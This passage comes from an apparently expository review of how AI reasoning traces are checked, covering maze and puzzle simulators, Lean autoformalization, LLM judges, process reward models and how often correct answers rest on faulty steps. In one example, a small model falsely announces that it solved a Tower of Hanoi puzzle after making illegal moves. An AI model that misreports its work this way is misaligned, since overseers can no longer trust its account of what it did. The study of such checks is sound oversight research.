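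As in iGSM, validity fell on problems longer than those in training. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 mazes for which the correct trace was 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, and tested it on shorter and longer ones:

| Length of the correct trace (tokens) | Correct paths (%) | Valid traces among correct paths (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0 | 61.7 |
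| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2 | 51.8 |

They then trained models on 500,000 mazes, either with the correct traces or with traces swapped between mazes. Half of the comparison used mazes without loops and the other half used cave-like mazes with randomly placed walls. Afterwards they trained each model further with GRPO. The next table shows the results on new mazes of the kind used in training:

| Mazes and traces in training | Correct paths before GRPO (%) | Correct paths after GRPO (%) | Valid traces among correct paths, before and after (%) |
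|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1, 98.2 |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0, 0 |
| Cave-like, correct traces | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1, 43.4 |
| Cave-like, swapped traces | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0, 0 |

The models with swapped traces matched or beat those with correct ones, although every trace they wrote was a search of some other maze. A model trained on loop-free mazes without any traces found only 10.0% of the paths, so the irrelevant traces apparently helped a lot. They also helped on unfamiliar caves generated by a random walk, which neither training set included. There, the model trained on cave-like mazes with swapped traces scored 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for the one trained on such mazes with correct traces.

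GRPO raised accuracy in every row and left validity almost unchanged for the loop-free model. For the cave-like model with correct traces, validity among correct paths fell by nearly half. Newly solved mazes do not account for all of this drop. The model gave a correct path with a valid trace for about 46% of the mazes before GRPO and only 39% afterwards. It therefore no longer produced valid traces for some mazes that it used to get entirely right, which a reward for correct outcomes does not prevent.

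### Why irrelevant traces help in one task and not the other

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies made their problems harder in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes have a different layout but the same 30 × 30 grid. A longer iGSM problem adds operations that depend on one another, and a model can do only a limited number of these before it has to write something down. A relevant trace stores intermediate results for later steps to use, which a trace from another problem cannot do.

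Other experiments they cite support this. Models have answered better with meaningless filler tokens on a task whose parts they could compute in parallel, but filler does not seem to replace a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that rows of dots did not help with word problems.

The explanation accounts for the results on harder problems better than those on familiar ones. Compared with no trace, swapped traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3% on ordinary loop-free mazes but lowered it slightly on ordinary iGSM problems. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that consistency matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. They also speculate that the extra text works like a better prompt by bringing the problem closer to what the model saw in training.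 Neither idea explains why consistent but irrelevant text failed in iGSM. Testing the swapped-trace models on increasingly long mazes would help, because the explanation based on dependent operations predicts that their advantage would disappear.

### Objections to the small-model experiments

These models are tiny and were trained on only one kind of puzzle, and Puduppully and colleagues agree that their results do not carry over directly to the most capable systems. Valmeekam and colleagues offer some evidence about larger models, since they also trained Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained model with 8 billion parameters, on mazes with traces in structured English. They describe the results as largely consistent with those of the small models, but the numbers on the value of swapped traces look rather different.

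| Test mazes | Accuracy without traces (%) | With correct traces (%) | With swapped traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, same generator as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| No loops, long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Caves from a random walk | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Correct traces beat swapped ones on all four tests, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on three of them. So the small-model finding that irrelevant traces work as well as relevant ones did not hold for the pre-trained model. Trace validity still fell on unfamiliar problems, however. When the model trained on correct traces found a correct path, its trace was always valid in loop-free mazes but only 33.7% of the time in random-walk caves.

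Another objection is that a model may calculate correctly inside its network and then write the steps down badly. Some of the iGSM traces suggest this. In one of them, a line should have multiplied a quantity by zero. The model named a different quantity, whose value was 13, but still used the correct 0 in the calculation, as if it already had the number from somewhere else.

Puduppully and colleagues accept the objection and say they did not measure whether traces reflect the computation behind the answer. An invalid trace shows that the written argument is flawed, but not how the model reached its answer. But if the computation can be sound when the trace is invalid, as this defense of the model assumes, then the answer did not depend on the argument as written, and a valid trace may be no closer to the real computation.

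### Puzzle simulators and larger models

When a task has exact rules, a program can check some of what a large reasoning model writes, even in ordinary language. In the best-known attempt, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 four puzzles of adjustable size (*The Illusion of Thinking*, June 2025). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of $n$ disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

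In the Tower of Hanoi, a simulator can track the disks and report the first illegal move, even when the model ends by confidently claiming success. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B played a seven-disk game correctly for 22 moves, put disk 5 on top of disk 3 at move 23, and continued illegally for another 40 lines. It then announced that all the disks had reached the target peg, after about half the 127 moves the puzzle requires.

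Shojaee and colleagues also ran the simulators on the candidate solutions inside Claude's traces. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On harder puzzles, the correct solutions came later, and beyond a certain puzzle size the traces contained no correct solutions. These checks covered the lists of moves that Claude considered, but not the reasoning that connected them, so they reveal less about a trace than the iGSM checker does.

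The paper drew most attention for its claim that accuracy collapses to nearly zero once puzzles exceed a certain size. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. Some models had cut their move lists short, writing that this was to save space. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the models had scored zero for not solving it. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

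The objection about River Crossing was right, and a revised version of the Apple paper limits that puzzle to fewer than six pairs. The objection about length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks would still fit within the 64,000 available tokens by Lawsen's own estimate, and most models failed before nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any model could have run out of tokens. Giving the models the algorithm did not help.

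Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) tested the output limit directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, and it still struggled at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it managed 100 pairs with a boat that holds four but had trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three, so the number of moves is evidently a poor guide to difficulty.

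Part of the apparent collapse may also come from marking a whole solution wrong for a single bad move. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. A constant error rate does not explain all the results, since Claude failed within 50 moves on a 12-disk puzzle but went more than 100 moves without a mistake on a 10-disk one. Lawsen asked for a program and Apple asked for a list of moves, which test different abilities, because a model can know a procedure without carrying it out reliably. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what current models can do.

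### Translating ordinary language into Lean

Outside puzzles such as those with disks or mazes, most reasoning has to be translated into a formal language before a program can check it. The usual choice in mathematics is Lean, a proof assistant whose core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every inference follows Lean's rules. Using a language model to do this translation is called *autoformalization*.

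*Safe* (2025) checks individual steps of a trace by translating them into Lean. If a step transforms one inequality into another, the system writes a Lean statement with the first as the premise and the second as the conclusion to prove. The translator may mark steps as needing no check or as beyond Lean, and those steps remain unchecked. If the system fails to find a proof, the step may be false, the translation may be wrong, or the proof may be too hard to find.

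The greater danger is a translation that Lean accepts but that means something else. In the survey problem about basketball and chess, a translator might render the model's last step as 80 + 60 = 140, which Lean will happily prove. If $B$ and $C$ are the students who like each, the step actually claims that

$$|B| = 80,\ |C| = 60,\ |B \cap C| = 40 \ \Rightarrow\ |B \cup C| = 140$$

which is false, because the union has 100 members. A translator that tries to be helpful can do even more damage. If it adds the assumption that nobody likes both, which the addition would need, the premises contradict each other and Lean will accept a proof of 140 or of any other number.

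Recent systems therefore check separately whether the Lean code compiles and whether it matches the meaning of the original problem. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) has the translating model revise each statement until it passes both a syntax check and a consistency check against the original problem. *MathAdv* (2026) calls unaided translations "highly unreliable" even at producing code that compiles. It sends the compiler's error messages back to the model until the code compiles, then has a second model and a human expert check the meaning.

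Translating a whole proof adds the risk that the Lean version proves the theorem by a different route, in which case its success would not show whether the original steps are sound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) uses a language model to compare the written steps with the Lean steps, separately from Lean's check of the proof. The comparison ignores differences in wording, order and level of detail.

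All these checks of meaning depend on the kind of judgement that formal proof was supposed to replace. That judgement can be poor. GPT-4o, for example, made mistakes when it translated and tagged solutions for Samineni and colleagues. Still, checking a translation is a narrower job than checking the argument, especially when there is only one statement to compare. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, the kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the statement in the Lean file, but a person still has to read that statement to see whether it is the intended one.

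### A proof that nobody had to read

For a finished proof, the translation problem can shrink to about a page. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof that the matrix multiplication exponent $\omega$ is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes roughly $n^\omega$ arithmetic operations when $n$ is large, and many researchers had expected $\omega$ to be 2.

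OpenAI also released a Lean version. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, found its statement of the theorem short and readable. The statement specifies which operations an algorithm may use, counts each as one unit, requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly and gives the resulting exponent as 9/4. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, rebuilt all 257,771 lines of the proof from the source and checked them with two separate kernels. Both accepted the proof, which has no gaps and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

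Someone who trusts Lean and understands the statement can therefore accept the theorem without reading the 111 pages or any of the model's reasoning trace. The theorem would be just as secure if the trace were muddled, deceptive or missing. But the certificate covers only what the statement contains. Maier notes that the Lean version leaves out algorithms that use division, which the paper includes, and the paper's exact bound for matrices of a given size.

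A certificate also does not identify what is interesting in a proof. One step of the argument, about how hard it is to check whether all the items in a list are different, implies a result about computer circuits that researchers had sought since the 1970s. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not notice the implication until two outside mathematicians read the paper.

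## Asking experts or language models to find the first false step

Most traces can't be checked against exact rules or a Lean statement. A solution about metal fatigue or violin vibrations, for example, needs a reader who knows the subject, either a human expert or an LLM judge. Evaluators usually ask that reader to identify the first false step or report that there is none, so the reader doesn't have to grade steps that build on a mistake.

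### Rules for marking a trace

To identify the first false step, an expert or language model needs a solution that is divided into steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked models to number their steps as they wrote. A language model can also insert breaks into existing solutions. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, did this for a benchmark of mathematical solutions and discarded any solution whose final answer changed when the breaks were inserted.

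Definitions of an error differ mostly in how they treat missing justification. Yeadon and colleagues define the first false step as the earliest one containing a false statement about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. They count a missing derivation only if it leads to a false statement. Zheng and colleagues count a missing condition or justification if it affects the solution's validity. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), who grade Olympiad-style proofs in *Hard2Verify*, are stricter. They fail a step if it relies on a result that is not properly justified in the trace, or if it derives from an earlier mistake. A true but unproved inequality could therefore pass under Yeadon and colleagues' definition and fail under the one in *Hard2Verify*.

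The first false step may not be the one that made the answer wrong. In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, a body falls from height $R$. Step 2 of the trace gives the height as $2R$, and the later steps use $2R$ consistently. Step 7 makes a separate mistake, which determines the final number. Annotators still label step 2, which spares them the less reliable judgement of which error mattered.

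Exploration caused the most disagreement when the team tried out its rules. They decided that a trace may propose an approach, test it and drop it, but that a false claim made along the way is an error even if the trace later corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule in its labelling prompt, which instructs a language model to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it.

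A judge that cannot see the later steps may mistake a useful detour for an error. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found that showing its judge the rest of the trace cut the share of errors it put in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%. However, a judge that sees a step lead to success may accept a false claim in it.

Labelling only the first false step can also be too little for long traces. If a model makes a mistake on line 40 and recovers on line 60, that label doesn't show whether the next thousand lines are sound. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore labels later steps too. Steps that build on a mistake count as wrong, and steps that correct it or start a new, error-free approach count as right.

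Whatever the rules, annotators should judge the final answer and the reasoning separately. If they infer one label from the other, they will miss traces that reach a correct answer through a false step.

### How well experts agree

Yeadon and colleagues tested their rules in a pilot in which six annotators independently marked 18 physics solutions. Pairwise agreement was 0.930 on whether the final answer was correct and 0.859 on whether the reasoning contained an error. Agreement on the exact step was only 0.434, or 0.643 if answers one step apart counted as agreement.

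The annotators also rated each trace's coherence, and 92.2% of the ratings were identical. Two people who gave the common rating that often, but at random and without reading the traces, would agree at least 85% of the time. The team dropped the rating because it carried almost no information. They also dropped a classification of error types because two categories accounted for about three quarters of the judgements. The coherence result suggests that the automatic scores described earlier have limited use, at least for traces from strong models, because the experts found hardly any variation for such scores to track.

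Zheng and colleagues had three experts mark each solution and, if they disagreed, added up to two more until three gave the same verdict. The first three agreed on 95.9% of error-free solutions to grade-school problems, but on 47.8% of faulty solutions to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. Discarding them makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably removes many of the hardest cases, so a judge may do better on the benchmark than on ordinary traces.

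Even experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. That helped, but a reader who knows the answer is right may read the steps less critically.

### Process reward models

Having experts read traces is slow, and developers want step scores for millions of them. A process reward model scores each step. Lee and Hockenmaier explain that it is usually a language model with a small extra output layer, and that its training labels may record either whether a step is valid or whether it is useful.

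Validity labels generally come from people, as in PRM800K, a public set of step labels for mathematical solutions. Usefulness labels can come from a program. From each step, the program samples several rollouts, meaning continuations to a final answer, and scores the step by the share that end correctly:

$$\hat{u}(s_i) = \frac{\text{rollouts from } s_i \text{ that reach the correct answer}}{\text{all rollouts from } s_i}$$

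In the bakery problem, suppose a trace contains the false step 36 − 10 = 24. If six of eight rollouts correct the error and still reach the right answer, 30, the false step scores 0.75. A true step in a very hard problem might score 0.25 because the model usually fails later.

Zheng and colleagues point out that this method's labels depend on the model that writes the rollouts, and that models often reach correct answers despite false steps. On their benchmark, Math-Shepherd, a model trained on rollout labels, scored 31.5, while a model they trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. The two started from different base models, which may explain part of the gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low score for a model trained on automatic labels.

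### What the benchmarks measure

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, and a judge must name the first false step in each or declare the solution free of errors. If $a$ is the share of faulty solutions for which the judge names the right step, and $b$ is the share of error-free solutions that it passes, its score is the harmonic mean

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean gives a low score to a judge that passes nearly everything. On the Omni-MATH problems, Math-Shepherd passed 73.0% of the error-free solutions but found only 14.2% of the errors. The harmonic mean of these two rates is 23.8%, while their ordinary average is 43.6%.

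In December 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 on ProcessBench and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, tested newer models on it and on their own benchmark of 3,595 solutions to problems in science and logic:

| Judge | ProcessBench (mathematics) | LSR-Ben (science and logic) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with thinking | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | 81.0 | 56.7 |
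| GPT-5.5, with thinking | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 78.3 | 37.4 |

None of these beats o1-mini's 2024 score in mathematics. Different prompts may explain this, as may the labeling mistakes that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The table is therefore a better guide to the drop outside mathematics than to progress over time. The drop is steepest for the process reward model, which its developers trained on mathematics.

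The two kinds of judge also make different mistakes. On faulty LSR-Ben solutions, the four best process reward models missed the first error 52.7% of the time on average, about twice as often as the four best general language models. The language models more often flagged a sound step before the error as wrong. GPT-5.5 with thinking switched off did this in 41.7% of faulty solutions.

Models' tendency to approve bad steps is clearer on harder mathematics. Pandit and colleagues had experts mark 1,860 steps from proofs and solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on this set. GPT-5 did best with 69.7, and the weaker judges approved nearly every step. Some of the drop from ProcessBench may come from stricter rules about justification rather than harder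 mathematics.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests for particular kinds of error. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions to add faults such as contradictions, missing conditions, circular reasoning and redundant steps. Human readers scored 83.8 and the best model 68.8. By November 2026, Zhang and colleagues had reached 74.6 with a 14-billion-parameter process reward model that reads the whole trace. The same model scored 75.8 on ProcessBench. Because GPT-4o planted the errors in PRMBench, a model that scores well may not be as good at finding the mistakes that models make on their own. The overall score also combines the ability to find false steps with the ability to find redundant ones, which are not false.

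Song and colleagues then used seven process reward models to pick the best of eight sampled solutions. A model's PRMBench score had almost no relation to how often it picked a correct answer (Somers' D was −0.05). Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but picked correct answers slightly more often than a Qwen model that scored 18.5 points higher. All seven picked correct answers at similar rates, so their order could easily change in another test. Still, a judge can evidently be good at choosing answers without being good at finding false steps.

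### Eight judges on hard physics

Yeadon and colleagues separated these two abilities directly. They took the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, and kept those without images that required an exact answer and several steps to solve. After they dropped questions that were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer, 79 remained. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question once, which gave 237 traces. These traces are solutions the models wrote out on request, not their raw chains of thought, which the three companies withhold.

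Physicists marked 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated the labels for all 237. The two sets of labels matched 79.3% of the time on whether a trace covered by both contained an error. Where both identified a step, it was the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. In the final labels, 130 traces had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer and an error, and 24 had a correct answer and an error.

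Eight other models, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then judged the traces. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty traces that a judge flags and the share of error-free traces that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5, and judges that flag nearly everything also score close to 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of the faulty traces but also flagged 92% of the error-free ones, so it scored 0.525. Fable 5 did best with 0.844.

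Those results are for judges that did not see the reference answer. When the team supplied it and described it as known to be correct, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. When they supplied it as an unverified suggestion, the mean was 0.712. The judges seem to have become much better at checking reasoning, but a judge that reads no reasoning could do better still. Suppose it only compares the trace's final answer with the reference and flags any mismatch. It catches the 83 faulty traces with wrong answers, misses the 24 with correct answers and raises no false alarms:

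$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{83}{107} + \frac{130}{130}\right) = \frac{0.776 + 1}{2} = 0.888$$

This beats every judge that worked without the answer, including Fable 5. Other measures reveal how little it can do:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy, all traces | Balanced accuracy, traces with correct answers | Faulty traces with the right step named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of eight judges, no reference answer | 0.637 | 0.586 | 0.261 |
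| Mean of eight judges, certified answer | 0.796 | 0.597 | 0.379 |
| Hypothetical judge that only compares answers | 0.888 | 0.500 | 0 |

When the real judges were given the certified answer, almost all their improvement in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers, where the share caught rose by about 30 percentage points. Qwen3-32B then caught 96% of these traces and Fable 5 caught 99%, although Fable 5 had been far better than Qwen3-32B without the answer. On the 24 faulty traces with correct answers, the share caught fell from about 52% to 44%. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from −19.6 to +3.0 percentage points, so there is no evidence of a gain, and the decline could be due to chance. The prompt had included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

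The same pattern appeared when judges gave a verdict before seeing the certified answer. Of the traces they had initially passed, they then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers but only 18.0% of the faulty ones with correct answers.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, also found no consistent benefit from giving four small or inexpensive models the correct answers on PRMBench. Eleven of twelve comparisons showed no significant difference, and each model's overall accuracy in finding the first error changed by only about one percentage point. This may be because many of the planted errors don't change the final answer, so comparing answers would not reveal them.

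### Certifying a wrong answer

Traces with wrong answers may differ from those with correct answers in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. To exclude these differences, Yeadon and colleagues kept each trace the same and changed only the answer they told the judge was correct. They left out one judge, Kimi K3, because they could not control the randomness of its output.

For 82 faulty traces with wrong answers, they told the models that the trace's wrong answer was correct. The share of traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the models were given the correct answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these traces when given no answer and 19% when given the wrong one.

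The judges even passed traces in which they had already found an error. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact false step without being given an answer. Judges passed the trace in 98 of those cases when given the false certificate, but in only two when given the true one.

The team also took 50 error-free traces and told the judges that a wrong answer, given by another model to the same question, was certified correct. The flag rate rose by 58 percentage points. In 165 of the 199 new flags, the judge blamed a step before the conclusion. If these traces were correctly labeled error-free, the judges were finding faults in sound steps to explain why the answers disagreed.

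Checking a trace against a reliable answer key is reasonable, because a trace that contradicts the key must contain a mistake or misread the question. But answer keys can be wrong. Of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. The team corrected the answers for the questions it kept, but an evaluator who trusted the original key could have rewarded a model for reproducing the key's mistakes.

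### Correct answers with false steps

The 24 traces with correct answers and false steps are the most worrying group for anyone who checks only answers. Most of their errors turned out to be harmless to the conclusion:

| Role of the error | Traces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In an exploratory branch, or repaired later | 8 | The trace gives a quantity as 1, later calculates it correctly and uses the correct value |
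| In a claim that the answer did not need | 7 | The trace misdescribes the phase of a wave when the question asks for its amplitude |
| In a number or formula, with no effect on the answer | 7 | The same wrong factor enters a calculation twice and cancels out |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 | See below |

One of the two substantive failures came from a question about fitting a mute to a violin, which included whether a resonance frequency would go up or down. The model answered "down" based on an argument that an amplitude would fall. That was the wrong quantity, but the answer was correct because the added mass also lowers the frequency. The other question was how many values in a physical model lie below 14. The reasoning contained an argument that two of them were exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. The count was still right because both are below 14.

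So only two of the 237 traces reached a correct answer without a valid argument for it. The other 22 traces in the group mainly test whether a judge notices a false statement, which is a different skill from recognising that an answer lacks support. A separate test is needed to show whether judges can tell which steps an answer depends on. The eight repaired or exploratory errors count only because of the rule about exploration, and a rubric that allowed them would shrink the group by a third.

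The labels for this group are the least certain. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24, and the people who set the labels knew the correct answers, which may have led them to miss subtle errors in traces that reached the right answer. The false-certificate experiment depends less on these labels, because nearly everyone agreed on which final answers were wrong. Through an oversight, Fable 5 helped settle about three disputed traces before it served as a judge, but excluding its judgments barely changes the results. All the questions were in physics, and nobody had trained a model to hide its errors, so the figures don't predict how well judges would catch deliberate deception.

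### Designing the judge's task

To test whether a judge can check reasoning, an evaluator should hide the reference answer, because a score obtained with the answer does not show how well the judge would do on an open problem. In practical use, a reliable answer can still help, since it exposes many faulty traces with little effort. An evaluator can easily test whether a judge relies on the answer by swapping the certified answer, as Yeadon and colleagues did, and seeing whether the verdict on the same trace changes.

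Studies should report results separately for traces with correct answers and traces with wrong answers. If most faulty traces in a sample end in wrong answers, a checker can score well overall while missing nearly all the faulty traces that end in correct ones. The correct-answer group must also be large enough to give a clear result, and 24 traces were too few to show whether the certified answer did harm.

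The judge should name the false step, and the evaluator should score that location. When given the certified answer, the judges in the physics study missed fewer faulty traces, but the share they flagged at a step after the true first error rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. A count of flags would record these late flags as successes. Accepting a neighbouring step as correct does not help much, because it also makes lucky guesses easier. After correction for chance, the judges' scores without the answer were almost the same under both rules, 0.199 and 0.201.

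Experts often name different steps as the first false one, so a perfect location score is not a realistic target. But ambiguous labels do not explain all the misses. On the 19 traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the step, the judges working without the answer named it only 38% of the time.

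## Estimating how often a correct answer comes with faulty reasoning

Zheng and colleagues (2024) had experts check language models' correct solutions to Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems, and the experts found a false step in 51.8% of them. Other estimates run from under 1% to almost 70%. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, had language models grade the steps of three small models. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026), in *EngTrace*, used a program to recompute the arithmetic in solutions to engineering problems. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, had people check answers to questions about supplied passages, and counted a step as faulty if the passages neither stated nor implied its claim.

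| Source and task | What counts as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, GSM8K | Any false step, according to experts | 3.5% of correct answers had a fault |
| Zheng and colleagues, Omni-MATH | Any false step, according to experts | 51.8% of correct answers had a fault |
| Advani, GSM8K | An average step score below 0.8, according to LLM judges | 44.3% to 62.7% of correct answers had a fault, depending on the model |
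| Gull and colleagues, engineering | A written calculation that a program finds wrong | 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers had a fault, depending on the model |
| Pham and colleagues, passages | Any unsupported step, according to annotators | 49.5% of faulty traces had a correct answer |

Problem difficulty explains part of the range. Zheng and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind 18.8% of correct answers on the competition set MATH and 32.2% on OlympiadBench, two datasets that fall between GSM8K and Omni-MATH in difficulty. The solutions came from twelve Qwen and Llama models released in 2024 or earlier, so these rates describe older models. The rates may also be too low for hard problems, because the team discarded solutions that experts disagreed about, and those were probably faulty more often than the rest.

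### Two percentages that look alike

Pham and colleagues' 49.5% looks like a close match for the 51.8% on Omni-MATH, but the denominators differ. Zheng and colleagues took correct answers and asked how many had a fault, whereas Pham and colleagues took traces with a fault and asked how many reached the correct answer. The Omni-MATH counts allow both calculations:

| | Faulty solution | Error-free solution | Total |
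|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 259 | 241 | 500 |
| Wrong answer | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 759 | 241 | 1,000 |

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{259}{500} = 51.8\% \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{faulty}) = \frac{259}{759} = 34.1\%$$

(The zero is there because the team discarded the few wrong answers in which experts found no error.)

The second rate also depends on how many answers are correct. Zheng and colleagues deliberately collected equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Suppose instead that a model gets 800 of 1,000 problems right, and that faulty reasoning accompanies 51.8% of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones. Then 414 of its 614 faulty solutions, or 67%, have correct answers. For a model with the same fault rates that gets 200 problems right, the figure is 104 of 904, or about 11%. The second rate is about six times as high for the more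 accurate model, even though correct answers from the two models are equally likely to come with faulty reasoning.

Converting one rate into the other takes two more numbers, the share of all traces that are faulty and the share of answers that are correct:

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{faulty})\,P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{correct})}$$

If 40% of traces were faulty and 65% of all answers were correct, the 49.5% rate of correct answers among faulty traces would mean that about 30% of correct answers came with faulty reasoning. If 70% of traces were faulty and 60% of all answers were correct, that share would be about 58%.

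Pham and colleagues' sample is also unusual. They chose its 437 traces because three LLM judges had disagreed about them. This makes the sample a demanding test of judges, but it leaves out many traces with obvious errors and many that are plainly good, so their percentage doesn't apply to the models' ordinary output.

### How the rules and the judges change the rate

On GSM8K, Zheng and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 3.5% of solutions with correct answers, while Advani found it in 55.4% on average. Advani's three judges scored each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and a trace counted as flawed if its average fell below 0.8. This rule is lenient for long traces. If one step scores 0 and the rest score 1, a four-step trace averages 0.75 and fails, but a ten-step trace averages 0.9 and passes, even if the answer depends on the wrong step. Zheng and colleagues failed a solution for a single false step,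 so Advani's cutoff alone can't explain the higher rate.

The judges probably account for much of the gap, although the models also differed and Advani's may have reasoned worse. If 3.5% were the true rate and the judges caught every flawed trace, they would also have had to fail about 54% of the sound ones. That is a high share, but one judge in the physics study failed 92%. Advani's judges agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa was 0.657, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but judges can share a bias. For grade-school arithmetic, the experts' figure is easier to believe.

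Few of the flags raised by Gull and colleagues' program are wrong. The program recomputes each calculation it can read, using the numbers printed in that calculation, and an expert confirmed 171 of the 189 flags on which they reached a decision. But it misses many faults. In a set of responses that experts had marked step by step, the program and an LLM judge together found only 36% of the flawed steps behind correct answers. The team also planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. The automatic checks caught none of them, and each of four LLM judges caught at most about a third. The 0.6% to 23.2% range is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of all faults.

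These rates also depend on how much working a model writes down, so a model could lower its rate just by showing less of its arithmetic. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate, 23.2%, but it displayed about 10 calculations per response. Claude Sonnet 5 displayed about five and had a rate of 14.3%. Dividing each rate by the number of calculations per response gives roughly 2.3 flagged answers per 100 calculations for Qwen and 2.7 for Claude, which makes Claude's the higher of the two.

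### Grading whole proofs

Contests that require proofs give an evaluator much less reason to worry about lucky answers. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns this expression:

$$\frac{\binom{n}{0}^k + \binom{n}{1}^k + \dots + \binom{n}{n}^k}{n+1}$$

Contestants had to find every positive integer $k$ for which the expression is an integer for every $n$, and prove their answer. Setting $n = 2$ turns the expression into $(2 + 2^k)/3$, which is an integer exactly when $k$ is even. This rules out odd $k$ and makes "all even $k$" an easy guess. Proving that every even $k$ works for every $n$ is the hard part. Graders who checked only the answer would give the guess full marks, but graders in a proof contest give it very few.

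Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested eleven reasoning models on that year's six USAMO problems, starting within hours of their release. Two experts graded each solution out of seven points. The contest publishes no marking schemes, so the team wrote its own from solutions it had verified, giving partial credit for substantial progress. On the problem that asked which values of $k$ qualify, no model averaged more than 0.3 points. QwQ worked out that all even numbers qualify but gave only 2 as its answer, apparently because training had led it to put a single result in a box.

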